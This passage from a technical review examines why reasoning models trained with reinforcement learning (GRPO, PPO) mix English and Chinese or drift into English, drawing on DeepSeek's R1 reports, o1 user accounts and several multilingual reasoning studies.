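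PPO also differs in that its critic can assign a separate advantage to each token. If the critic correctly estimated the chance of success before and after a harmless switch of language, the switch would get an advantage near zero. In GRPO, the switch gets large positive and negative weights that have to cancel over many rollouts. PPO would therefore be less likely to entrench a behaviour by chance. It would still make a behaviour more common if that behaviour follows from good reasoning, because PPO, like GRPO, reinforces the reasoning. And a critic that had learned to associate Chinese with success could mistakenly give the switch itself a positive advantage, an error that GRPO avoids by having no critic.

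## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the mixing of English and Chinese

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's language mixing is the best-known habit to have appeared during GRPO training without any reward for it. DeepSeek described the model in a technical report in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025), published in *Nature* that September, gave more detail about the training. Both accounts report the mixing and say that an added reward can suppress it, but neither shows that it spread because mixed-language answers had higher advantages.

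### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek built R1-Zero from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. DeepSeek had trained the base model to predict text on 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English. Developers usually fine-tune such a model on worked solutions before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this step because it hypothesised that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. Worked solutions would also have given the model examples of reasoning in a single language.

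The training questions, all in Chinese or English, covered mathematics, programming, science and logic. GRPO compared answers in groups of 16, with equal weight on the accuracy and format rewards. The prompt did not specify a language. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands.

Neither reward depended on language, so mixed-language answers could receive higher advantages on average only if they were more often correct or more often in the right format.

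### What DeepSeek observed

In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo and colleagues describe R1-Zero's language mixing as occasional, but they say it appeared "often" during the training of its successor, R1, particularly when prompts involved multiple languages. They give no rate for either model. They did track ten words associated with reflection, such as "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that the frequency of these words rose five- to sevenfold over R1-Zero's training. They published no comparable curve for language mixing and no figure for how often the base model mixed languages before training.

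DeepSeek attributes the language mixing to the base model's training data, with varying confidence. The main text of the *Nature* article says that R1-Zero mixes languages because its base model was trained on several, especially English and Chinese. The supplement says only that this "might be the cause" when there is no reward for consistency.

### The language-consistency reward

For R1, DeepSeek tried to remove the mixing at several points. It first sampled R1-Zero's answers to thousands of questions, kept those that were correct and readable, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3, rewrite them. The instructions included "Translate the thinking process to the same language as the question." After human checks, these texts became the "cold-start" data, on which DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model before reinforcement learning. Mixing nevertheless appeared during the reinforcement learning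 that followed, so DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward:

$$R_{\text{language}} = \frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

A chain of thought entirely in the target language scores 1, and one with a fifth of its words in another language scores 0.8. DeepSeek added this score to the other rewards without a separate weight.

In the eight-answer algebra example, half of the mixed-language answers were correct, against a quarter of the others, so their average accuracy reward was higher by 0.25. If a fifth of the words in each mixed answer are in the wrong language, adding the language-consistency reward brings the average total to 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 for mixed answers and 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 for the rest. Training still favours mixing, but much less. If the share of wrong-language words is 30 per cent, the mixed answers average 1.2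 and training discourages mixing. In general, training discourages mixing when the average share of wrong-language words in mixed answers is larger than the accuracy gap.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the language reward much stronger than this suggests. Suppose that all eight answers are correct and only one contains foreign words, which make up a tenth of its text. The answers then differ only in their language reward, and the mixed answer gets an advantage of −2.65, which is what a single wrong answer among seven right ones would get. The advantage would be the same if only a hundredth of its words were foreign. The language reward also determines the whole update when all eight answers are wrong, so the model learns to write even wrong answers in one language.

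### What the ablation found

DeepSeek tested the language reward in an ablation, training a model with and without it. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is much smaller than R1-Zero and R1. According to the supplement, it had the same cold-start data as R1 and also mixed languages during reinforcement learning. Language consistency gradually declined over about 5,000 training steps without the reward but stayed stable with it. Scores on the AIME were comparable in the two runs, but the run with the reward scored slightly lower on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. DeepSeek accepted this loss because people prefer readable reasoning.

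This is good evidence that the reward works, and it also shows that consistency can decline during reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had first fine-tuned the model on reasoning cleaned of mixed languages, so the decline isn't simply carried over from pretraining. The decline was modest, however. The scale on DeepSeek's graph of consistency starts at 0.86, so even without the reward, at least about 86% of words were still in the target language.

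The measure also doesn't distinguish language mixing from writing entirely in the wrong language. An average consistency of 0.9 could mean that every chain of thought had a tenth of its words in another language, or that one in ten was entirely in the wrong language. The second case is language drift if it becomes more common during training.

The lower programming score might mean that mixing helped the model to reason, a possibility that other researchers have tested directly. But any second reward can reduce accuracy, because it adds updates unrelated to correct answers. DeepSeek could have separated the two explanations by training a third version with a reward of similar size for a property irrelevant to reasoning. The difference was also small, and the supplement describes only one run of each kind, so chance may account for part of it.

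Comparing R1-Zero with R1 itself does not settle the matter either. Guo and colleagues give scores for R1 at intermediate stages, including these:

| Model | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 50.0 |
| R1 after cold-start fine-tuning | 59.0 | 58.0 | 57.5 |
| R1 after reinforcement learning with the language reward | 74.0 | 73.9 | 63.5 |

CNMO is a Chinese mathematics competition for secondary schools. R1-Zero, which was free to mix languages, did better in mathematics than R1 at either stage, but the gap may not be due to R1's reasoning in a single language. R1 did better in programming, even though keeping to one language had lowered programming performance in the ablation. The models also differ in much besides language. The cold-start data taught R1 a conversational, first-person style, and DeepSeek attributes the drop after fine-tuning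 to the small size of that data set.

### Did mixed-language answers have higher advantages?

On the selection account, R1-Zero mixed languages more often as training went on because, among answers to the same question, those with mixed languages had higher advantages on average. DeepSeek's ablation supports the claim that mixing increased, but only for the 7-billion-parameter model. Mixing probably increased in R1-Zero too, but we can't tell by how much without a starting rate.

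Testing the second claim requires comparing answers within groups. For each question, a language-identification program could label every answer as mixed or unmixed. One would then subtract the mean advantage of the unmixed answers from that of the mixed ones, and average the differences over many questions. The comparison should cover several points in training, since the association may change. R1-Zero's training produced about 5.3 million answers, each with a reward, so there was plenty of data for this.

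DeepSeek did not publish this comparison. Among the supplement's 16 figures and 29 tables, only one figure deals with language consistency, and it shows the ablation. DeepSeek nearly had the data when it prepared the cold start, because it generated several R1-Zero answers to each of thousands of questions and filtered them for correctness and language mixing. Counting how many correct and incorrect answers mixed languages would have shown whether mixing was associated with correctness at the end of training, but not whether it was earlier, when the behaviour was developing.

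DeepSeek's description of R1's remaining faults gives some indirect support to the selection account. R1 may reason in English when a user asks a question in a language other than English or Chinese. Guo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the base model mainly uses Chinese and English and so gets better results when it reasons in them. If so, answers in those languages would have higher advantages in groups where the model also tried others. This would explain why a model prefers English and Chinese to other languages, but not why it alternates between the two.

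### Other explanations for the mixing

DeepSeek attributes the mixing to bilingual pretraining, which is hard to dispute as a partial explanation, because a model that had never learned Chinese could not slip into it. However, the pretraining data did not change during reinforcement learning, so it cannot alone explain why language consistency fell as the ablation went on. Something in the reinforcement learning must also have made the model mix languages more.

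The prompts could cause the mixing. An update on a Chinese question makes the Chinese sentences in its successful answers more likely, and some of this effect may carry over to English questions. Mixing could then increase even if every answer were wholly in the language of its question, so that no group contained both mixed and unmixed answers. DeepSeek's remark that mixing was worse when prompts involved multiple languages fits this explanation. It also fits the selection account, since bilingual prompts would produce more mixed answers for training to reinforce. Training one copy of the model on English questions alone and another on both languages would show how much the prompts contribute, but showing how they contribute would require the within-group comparison.

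A third possibility is that nothing kept the reasoning readable. R1-Zero's rewards did not depend on language, and its weak KL penalty did little to preserve its style. Fine-tuning on tidy examples can make a model consistent at first, but later updates may gradually undo this if no reward maintains it. This could explain why language consistency declined in the ablation, even if mixing had no benefit. It does not by itself explain why the model drifted into a second language rather than some other unreadable style. The bilingual data are again the natural explanation for that.

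Longer answers would by themselves also increase the share of answers that contain a language switch. Suppose the chance of a switch at each token is one in 20,000. An answer of 500 tokens then has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing a switch, and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 39 per cent chance. R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, so users could have seen much more mixing even if the chance of a switch at each token had not risen. This objection applies less to the ablation, which measured the share of words in the target language, because that share does not have to change with length.

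These explanations are compatible with one another and with selection. Pretraining could supply the second language, long answers could give the model more chances to use it, and differences in advantage could then reinforce the mixing. The published evidence does not show how much each contributed.

### DeepSeek's later models

DeepSeek kept working on language mixing after R1. TechNode's *DeepSeek releases V3.1-Terminus model with improved stability* (2025) lists less mixed Chinese-English output among the improvements in a September 2025 update, and DeepSeek says the change responded to users' reports. Neither the article nor DeepSeek explains how the mixing was reduced or how common it had been.

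*DeepSeek-V3.2*, a technical report from December 2025, describes training that still used GRPO and a language-consistency reward, now for reasoning and for agent tasks, in which the model uses tools over many steps. But the advantage is now the reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation, so the penalty for a few foreign words is proportional to their number. In the example of eight correct answers, the one with a tenth of its words in another language would get −0.09 instead of −2.65, while a single wrong answer among seven right ones would get −0.88.

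*DeepSeek-V3.2* also reports that a change in sampling helped preserve language consistency. Top-p sampling draws each token from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$. This creates a mismatch in training, because the model being updated still assigns some probability to the excluded tokens. DeepSeek therefore recorded which tokens were excluded at each point and excluded the same ones when calculating the update, a method it calls Keep Sampling Mask.

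If the method works as reported, some mixing may begin with improbable tokens drawn by chance. A Chinese word in the text makes further Chinese more likely, and if the answer is correct, GRPO reinforces the whole passage. Guo and colleagues mention no such restriction for R1-Zero's training, only a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The result is not evidence against selection, though, because removing rare switches also removes the variation on which selection could act. DeepSeek gives no figures that would separate the two effects.

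### Reports about OpenAI's o1

In the same month that DeepSeek published its report on R1-Zero, users noticed similar behaviour in OpenAI's reasoning model o1. Gizmodo's *Why Does ChatGPT's Algorithm Think in Chinese?* quotes Rishab Jain, who asked why o1 pro had started thinking in Chinese when none of the five or more messages in the conversation contained any Chinese.

People outside OpenAI offered explanations much like those for R1-Zero. Ted Xiao, quoted in TechSpot's *OpenAI's new AI model switches languages mid-reasoning*, pointed out that leading laboratories buy expert-level reasoning data from labelling companies. If Chinese speakers wrote some of this data, the model could have learned from it to reason in Chinese. Tiezhen Wang, an engineer at Hugging Face, thought the model might have learned to associate languages with subjects, much as he prefers to do arithmetic in Chinese,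 where every digit is a single syllable.

The o1 reports suggest that switching isn't unique to DeepSeek's models, but they are weak evidence about GRPO. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) confirms that o1 was trained with reinforcement learning, but OpenAI has not published the algorithm or the rewards. ChatGPT also showed users only a summary of o1's chain of thought, so some of the Chinese could have come from the summarising step. Users post the strange cases, so the reports don't show how often o1 switched or whether training had made it switch more.

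In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's AI Reasoning Model 'Thinks' In Chinese Sometimes* (2025), Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute for AI said that outsiders cannot verify such explanations for a deployed system as opaque as o1. R1-Zero is easier to study because DeepSeek released both its parameters and those of the base model. Anyone with enough computing power can give the two models the same questions, count how often each mixes languages, and check whether the mixed answers are more often correct. This comparison would not show what happened during the 10,400 training steps in between, because DeepSeek has released neither the intermediate models nor the sampled answers.

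## Whether language mixing helps models reason

If switching between English and Chinese makes a correct answer more likely, then GRPO rewards language mixing for its effect on accuracy, and the mixing is not incidental. Researchers who have tested this disagree. Forbidding switches lowered one model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 5.6 percentage points, but in another project's training run, answers containing foreign words generally earned lower rewards. The studies used different models, languages, tasks and measures.

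### Which models mix languages, and when

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested models from two families on the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH500 benchmark, in both Chinese and English. They counted a switch wherever the text changed language, ignoring formulas.

| Model | Training | Chinese problems with a switch | Tokens between switches (Chinese problems) | English problems with a switch |
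|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | pretraining only | 14.8% | 668 | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.8% | 1,987 | 0.0% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | RLVR | 77.4% | 217 | 0.6% |
| QwQ-32B | RLVR | 29.2% | 586 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | fine-tuning and human feedback | 8.4% | 3,575 | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | RLVR | 10.9% | 7,049 | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | RLVR with a language reward | 27.1% | 688 | 0.0% |

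Li and colleagues conclude that RLVR triggers the mixing, though they call this conclusion preliminary because these models also went through other training. Answer length accounts for part of the difference. QwQ-32B switches languages about as often per token as the base model, but its answers are nearly three times as long. Only QwQ-32B-Preview switches much more often per token.

R1-Zero mixed languages less than R1, contrary to DeepSeek's account. Li and colleagues suspect that their decoding method explains the discrepancy, because it always took the most probable token, whereas random sampling can produce less probable language switches. R1-Zero's base model switched languages on 32.2 per cent of the Chinese problems, but Li and colleagues disregard this figure because the model's output was so rambling. These results therefore don't show whether R1-Zero's training increased mixing.

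In *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025) covered 15 languages and found that models mix most when the question is in neither English nor Chinese. They measured mixing by the entropy of the languages across the lines of a chain of thought, which is zero when every line is in the same language. Entropy rose with difficulty. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's answers, it was 0.11 in elementary mathematics, 0.32 in high-school mathematics and 0.39 in college mathematics. On logic puzzles, the same model averaged 0.23, compared with 0.07 for the Llama model it was built from. That fine-tuning involved no reinforcement learning, so a model can also pick up mixing by imitation.

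### Comparing the scores of mixed and unmixed answers

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They used REINFORCE++, a relative of GRPO that also has no critic. A correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 1.5. Responses containing certain words from other languages generally scored lower than those without them, and the researchers concluded that mixing hinders reasoning.

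Differences in puzzle difficulty could produce this result even if mixing helped. Suppose a model gives 100 answers to easy puzzles and 100 to hard ones, and mixes languages in 20 of the easy answers and 80 of the hard ones. If mixing raises accuracy from 80 to 90 per cent on easy puzzles and from 20 to 30 per cent on hard ones, then 42 of the 100 mixed answers are correct, against 68 of the 100 unmixed ones. GRPO would still favour mixing here, because it compares answers to the same puzzle. The puzzles in *Logic-RL* had between three and seven characters, so their difficulty varied widely.

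Comparing answers to a single puzzle would remove this problem but leave another. A model may switch languages because its attempt is going badly, in which case the switch is a symptom of the failure. Xie and colleagues say that the word "recheck", which also accompanied low scores, probably signals the model's uncertainty. A Chinese word could signal uncertainty too.

Chinese words also became more common in the model's English responses over the first 1,800 training steps. If answers containing them had earned lower rewards than other answers to the same puzzle, selection should have made the words rarer. Either the association between Chinese words and reward was different within puzzles, or something other than selection was making the words more common. The training data were entirely in English, so Chinese prompts can't have been the source. Xie and colleagues speculate that some Chinese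 tokens might put the network into a state that suits the task, which is hard to reconcile with their conclusion that mixing does harm.

*Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (Lin and Jurgens, 2026) analysed 80,532 answers to questions in seven languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, using a statistical model designed to allow for differences in question difficulty. Answers reasoned mainly in English had about 1.9 times the odds of being correct, compared with those reasoned mainly in the language of the question. Among answers that mixed languages, those with an even balance of languages and accurate word choice were more likely to be correct, while those that switched frequently were less likely to be. This suggests that long stretches in each language work better than rapid alternation. However, the link with frequent switching is not robust, since Lin and Jurgens found no significant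 association in an earlier sample of about 7,000 answers from 17 models.

Ye, Feng and colleagues (2026) found a small association between more mixing and larger gains in accuracy in *x1*. They trained models to choose a reasoning language for each question, then examined cases where the model kept its usual language. On translated AIME problems, the net gain in correct answers was 0.85 per cent where the new model mixed more than the original and 0.11 per cent where it mixed less. On primary-school mathematics, the corresponding gains were 0.26 and 0.21 per cent. The extra training may have changed both the mixing and the accuracy, so the difference does not show that one caused the other.

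### Scores at successive GRPO checkpoints

None of these comparisons uses answers from a GRPO run in which mixing was spreading. Li and colleagues come closer in an appendix by testing each saved version of Tina-Open-RS1, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained with GRPO, on English MATH500 problems.

| Training step | Answers that mix languages | Mean score, mixed | Mean score, one language |
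|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.438 | 0.281 |
| 400 | 65.6% | 0.524 | 0.386 |
| 600 | 57.8% | 0.662 | 0.407 |
| 800 | 73.4% | 0.681 | 0.441 |
| 1,200 | 85.9% | 0.555 | 0.611 |
| 1,800 | 100% | 0.688 | – |

Mixed answers scored higher at the first four checkpoints, and mixing became universal, as would be expected if training selected for it. Li and colleagues conclude that GRPO reinforced mixing by giving the mixed answers higher advantages.

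The data are too limited to support that conclusion. The percentages are consistent with only 64 answers per checkpoint, which would leave nine unmixed answers at step 1,200, where the difference reverses. Li and colleagues describe the scores as relative to the group average, but the average they subtract equals the mean of all the answers at that checkpoint, so the comparison is across questions rather than within each one. If this model mixes languages more on hard problems, as others do, the table understates the benefit of mixing, but it could also overstate it.

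The starting rate is also odd, because a quarter of the answers to English problems mixed languages before training, whereas two larger models distilled from R1 never did so on English problems elsewhere in the paper. Still, this is the most direct published evidence that mixing accompanied higher scores while GRPO was making it more common.

### Forbidding the model to switch

An experiment can control for question difficulty by testing the same model on the same questions with and without language switching allowed. Constrained decoding prevents switching by setting the probability of every token in the unwanted language to zero at each step and rescaling the rest.

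Li and colleagues applied it to QwQ-32B-Preview, which mixed languages most of the models in their table. Restricting the model to Chinese on Chinese MATH500 problems lowered its accuracy from 90.6 to 85.0 per cent, a net loss of 28 problems out of 500. In a paired test, the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was 0.0017. But on 118 fill-in problems from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, the model did better when it could write only Chinese. Li and colleagues explain that the model reasons better in Chinese on these problems, probably because it saw many like them in Chinese during pretraining, but switches to English out of habit.

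Wang and colleagues restricted the script instead of the language, since scripts are easy to tell apart. They allowed only Latin letters, only Chinese characters (Han script), or various combinations, and used the same kind of knights-and-knaves puzzles as *Logic-RL*. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of three models distilled from R1.

| Language of the puzzle | No restriction | Puzzle's own script | Latin only | Han only | Latin and Han |
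|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 83 | 82 | 82 | 57 | 82 |
| Chinese | 66 | 65 | 56 | 65 | 66 |
| Arabic | 31 | 29 | 45 | 41 | 40 |
| Hindi | 35 | 5 | 59 | 39 | 57 |
| Japanese | 32 | 33 | 53 | 31 | 45 |

On English and Chinese puzzles, preventing the models from mixing the two scripts lowered scores by about one point. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the models did much better when they reasoned in Latin script, which in practice mostly means English. They did no better on average when allowed both Latin and Han script than when allowed Latin alone. The benefit in these puzzles therefore seems to come from using a language the model reasons well in, rather than from alternating between two such languages.

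The difference from the MATH500 result may be due to the models. QwQ-32B-Preview switched languages on 77 per cent of the Chinese problems and two of the distilled models on less than 24 per cent, so a ban removes less switching from the distilled models. Logic puzzles also contain few technical terms that a model might prefer to write in English.

Masking can also do harm, and *Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) analyses when it does. If the permitted tokens have a total probability of $Z$ at some step, masking multiplies each of their probabilities by $1/Z$. When the mask applies only to the final answer and the correct answer satisfies the constraint, masking can never make the correct answer less likely. Masking a chain of thought can, because it can remove good reasoning along with bad.

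Suppose QwQ-32B-Preview is partway through a Chinese sentence and gives the English word "undefined" a probability of 95 per cent. The ban then makes every Chinese continuation twenty times more likely, and the model has to continue from a sentence it would rarely have written. The loss of accuracy may come more from this disruption than from losing any advantage of English, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a hard constraint may itself reduce performance.

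One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that masking has such side effects. On Arabic puzzles, a 32-billion-parameter model scored 35 per cent without restrictions and 66 per cent when limited to Arabic, Latin and Han scripts. The mask should have changed little, because those three scripts cover all the languages they report in the model's unrestricted reasoning on these puzzles. Allowing only Arabic and Han raised the score to 81 per cent, far above the score with any single script. This is the best result for mixed scripts in the study, but the other two models showed nothing comparable.

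### Changing one switch at a time

Li and colleagues also tried a gentler intervention, in which they blocked or forced a switch at a single point, let the model finish freely, and checked whether the final answer changed. Of 2,670 such switches on the Gaokao problems, 76 per cent did not affect whether the answer was correct, 14 per cent helped and 10 per cent did harm. On the MATH500 problems reserved for testing, the figures were 79, 11 and 10 per cent.

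Most switches therefore do not change the result. Even the 14 and 10 per cent may overstate the effect of language, because changing any word early in a long chain of thought can alter the reasoning that follows. Replacing words with synonyms in the same language would show how often that happens.

Li and colleagues trained a probe, a small neural network that reads the model's internal activations, to predict whether a language switch would help or do harm. During decoding, they blocked the switches it predicted would do harm and forced those it predicted would help. Over five random splits of the data, accuracy rose by an average of 1.62 points (standard deviation 1.01) on MATH500 and 2.92 points (standard deviation 2.12) on the Gaokao problems. Each Gaokao test set had only about 24 problems, so the average gain there was less than one problem.

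On the Gaokao problems, the model did better in Chinese alone than when it mixed languages freely, yet two thirds of the probe's interventions promoted English. The probe was therefore not simply pushing the model towards its stronger language, which is some evidence that well-placed switches help. Intervening equally often at random points would be a useful control to show whether the probe's choice of switches mattered.

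### Useful strategy or by-product

Li and colleagues regard mixing as a strategy that models adopt because it helps them solve problems. Their best examples are technical terms. In a Chinese sentence about division by zero, QwQ-32B-Preview wrote "undefined" in English, which takes one token, while the Chinese alternatives take two and are more ambiguous. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (2025) describes another plausible use in the s1 models, which reason mainly in English. When these models mix languages, they usually quote a phrase from the question in its original language and then work out its meaning in English. If such a switch makes the next step more reliable, GRPO will reinforce the switch itself.

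Other switches in Li and colleagues' examples look more like by-products. QwQ-32B-Preview ends Chinese solutions with the English heading "Final Answer" and interrupts its reasoning with "wait a minute", probably because it learned these phrases from English examples. It also sometimes changes language completely when it is stuck, and often still fails to solve the problem.

Wang and colleagues studied models solving Arabic and Hindi puzzles with the logit lens, a method that shows which token each intermediate layer favours. As the puzzles became harder, the share of Latin script in the intermediate layers and in the written reasoning tended to change together, with correlations between 0.72 and 0.92 across seven levels of difficulty. This is consistent with the models switching to English because they reason better in it, but also with the English they use internally carrying over into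 the text.

Training a model to stay in one language, as DeepSeek did in its ablation, is a fairer test than masking, because the model has time to adapt. In *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, a separate team, Li, Li and colleagues (2026), used PPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without a reward for reasoning in the language of the question. With the reward, the model reasoned in the requested language in 99.8 per cent of answers, compared with 8.7 per cent without it. Accuracy across five non-English languages was nearly the same, at 60.1 per cent with the reward and 60.5 without it. Without the reward the model reasoned in English throughout, so the result concerns the choice of language more than mixing, but it shows that a model can learn to keep to a language with almost no loss of accuracy. Training QwQ-32B-Preview in the same way would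 show whether it can recover the 5.6 points it lost when Li, Xin and colleagues abruptly blocked English.

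## Reasoning that drifts from the user's language into English

Language drift is a change during training in which the whole chain of thought moves from the prompt's language to another, usually English. This happened to the Qwen model that Li, Li and colleagues trained without a language reward. Someone who reads only Ukrainian can't follow a solution written entirely in English, whereas language mixing leaves at least part of the reasoning in the user's language, and that reader can often follow a Ukrainian solution with a few English terms in it.

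Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, use the same term differently, to describe a model's reasoning departing from ordinary human language. They doubt that language mixing counts as drift in this sense, since bilingual people mix languages too.

### The Cross-lingual Collapse experiments

In *Cross-lingual Collapse*, later retitled *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how drift develops during GRPO. They had GPT-4o translate GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, into Chinese, Korean and Ukrainian, and trained small models on one language at a time. They did the same with 7,000 harder problems from SimpleRL-Zoo.

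They measure language by the word ratio, which is the target language's share of all the words in the model's answer. A program removes formulas from the answer, splits the rest into words and sorts these by script: Hangul for Korean, Cyrillic for Ukrainian, Chinese characters for Chinese and Latin letters for English. The method is simple and repeatable, but it would miss a drift between Ukrainian and Russian, which both use Cyrillic.

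The largest change occurred in Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model, during training on Ukrainian questions. Between steps 100 and 250, the share of Ukrainian words in its rollouts fell to almost zero, and English replaced them. Accuracy on Ukrainian test questions rose sharply over the same steps.

The table combines GSM8K results from both versions of the paper. The last column shows how much better each model did, before training, on the original English questions than on the translated ones.

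| Model | Training language | Accuracy before and after (%) | Word ratio before and after (%) | English lead before training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Chinese | 62.0 → 69.4 | 95.5 → 94.1 | 18 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Korean | 46.8 → 61.3 | 90.5 → 82.4 | 33 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Ukrainian | 53.8 → 70.9 | 97.9 → 0.3 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Chinese | 62.1 → 63.4 | 92.3 → 92.9 | 12 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Korean | 38.7 → 42.2 | 96.7 → 94.3 | 35 |
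| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Ukrainian | 34.8 → 39.7 | 98.8 → 99.3 | 39 |
| HyperCLOVA X 1.5B | Korean | 60.7 → 63.2 | 98.6 → 98.2 | 4 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Chinese | 25.5 → 59.8 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Korean | 6.6 → 46.5 | 93.7 → 14.3 | 64 |
| OLMo 2 1B | Ukrainian | 7.4 → 45.2 | 75.8 → 0.3 | 63 |

The earlier version tested Llama, Qwen and HyperCLOVA X, a model that the Korean company Naver built with a strong emphasis on Korean. Park and colleagues concluded that the drift depends on how much text exists in a language, since it was slight for Chinese, moderate for Korean and catastrophic for Ukrainian. The later version replaces HyperCLOVA X with OLMo 2, which drifted from Chinese as completely as from Ukrainian. Qwen continued to reason in Ukrainian, so the starting model matters at least as much as the language.

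Some other figures are inconsistent. In the earlier version, the text says HyperCLOVA X lost 8.3 points of Korean on the harder MATH500 problems, but the table shows a gain of 0.3. Llama's Ukrainian word ratio on MATH500 after training is 0.9 per cent in the earlier version and 5.6 per cent in the later one. Neither discrepancy affects the main finding.

Model size had little effect on whether a model kept to the user's language. After training on Chinese questions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used Chinese for 0.3 per cent of its words, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model stayed above 90 per cent.

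Park and colleagues also read the trained models' answers. Some were entirely in English, including one to a Japanese question about roses and dahlias, where the model called the dahlias daisies but still counted the flowers correctly. Others were in the user's language but had English headings such as "Annual Revenue" or Latin-letter names for algorithms and units. A word ratio near zero therefore indicates drift, but a small decline may only mean more English headings.

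### Whether English answers earned higher advantages

Park and colleagues explain the drift by selection, arguing that GRPO reinforces English reasoning whenever it leads to a correct answer to a Korean question. To test this, one would compare the advantages that the two languages receive. If $n_{i,\ell}$ is the number of tokens in language $\ell$ in rollout $i$, the average advantage of that language's tokens is

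$$\bar{A}_\ell = \frac{\sum_i n_{i,\ell}\, \hat{A}_i}{\sum_i n_{i,\ell}}.$$

Suppose a model gives eight answers to a Ukrainian question. Two are in English, and both are correct. The other six are in Ukrainian, and two of them are correct. Since half of the eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. If all the answers are equally long, the average advantage is +1.00 for English tokens and −0.33 for Ukrainian tokens.

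The earlier version of the paper by Park and colleagues lists as a contribution its claim that advantage signals "rapidly shift toward English tokens". Their rollout analysis, however, rests on two answers from Qwen to one Korean question about the ages of two brothers. One answer is in Korean and the other in English, but both arrive at 32 and receive the full reward, so they would have had equal advantages in the same group. The example shows that English reasoning can earn the reward, but not that it earned more than Korean reasoning. Park and colleagues did not publish average advantages by language, which would have been the most direct evidence that GRPO's weighting favours one.

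The later version has better, though still indirect, evidence. Park and colleagues gave the larger OLMo 2 model each test problem in both English and Chinese, before and after training on Chinese questions. The share it solved only in English fell from 35.8 to 9.9 per cent, and the share it solved in both languages rose from 46.4 to 79.7 per cent. Since the model had nearly stopped writing Chinese, it probably improved by applying its English reasoning to Chinese questions. Park and colleagues also point out that, of the problems the trained model solved in Chinese, it also solved 95.7 per cent in English, but that figure was already about 94 per cent before training, so it adds little evidence.

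The strongest case for selection comes from *Beyond English-Centric Training*, in which Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Base on mathematics questions in English, Chinese or German. They then measured how often each copy answered MATH500 problems in the language of the question.

| Language of training questions | English problems | Chinese problems | German problems |
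|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 99.4% | 91.4% | 94.5% |
| English | 99.9% | 89.0% | 96.2% |
| Chinese | 99.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| German | 99.7% | 4.8% | 0.0% |

The copy of the model trained on English questions showed almost no change in its Chinese and German reasoning. It should have drifted too if reinforcement learning merely weakened a model's habits, or if training in English carried over to other languages. Only the copies trained on Chinese or German questions stopped answering in those languages. On those questions, GRPO could favour English answers over others in the same group. Nearly all answers to English questions were already in English, so GRPO had almost no answers in other languages to select against. The copy trained on Chinese also stopped using German, so it seems to have learned a general habit of leaving the question's language.

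The drift is probably not due to chance, since several models from different developers drift towards English. But Huang and colleagues did not publish advantages by language either, so the size of the pressure towards English remains unknown.

### Difficulty and the starting model

Selection for accuracy does not fully explain the drift. If it did, models should drift most where their accuracy lead in English is largest, and only OLMo 2 fits this pattern. Llama drifted completely in Ukrainian, where its English lead was 26 points, but only slightly in Korean, where the lead was 33. Qwen did not drift in Ukrainian despite a lead of 39 points.

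One likely reason is that the models differed in how often they wrote in English at the start of training, since a rare behaviour spreads slowly at first. The initial word ratios do not measure this, because the few non-Ukrainian words may be headings in Ukrainian answers. Counting the answers written entirely in English during the first steps would test this explanation.

Training on harder problems can start a drift in a model that seemed stable. Qwen kept to Korean when Park and colleagues trained it on GSM8K alone. When they added the SimpleRL-Zoo problems, its Korean word ratio fell to 14.5 per cent on GSM8K and 2.1 per cent on MATH500, while its MATH500 accuracy rose from 25.7 to 46.7 per cent. That comparison exaggerates the effect of difficulty, because the model given the harder problems trained for 2,000 steps and the other for 1,000. After 1,000 steps each, the ratios on MATH500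 were 69 per cent with the harder problems and 88 per cent without them, and those on GSM8K were 89 and 94 per cent.

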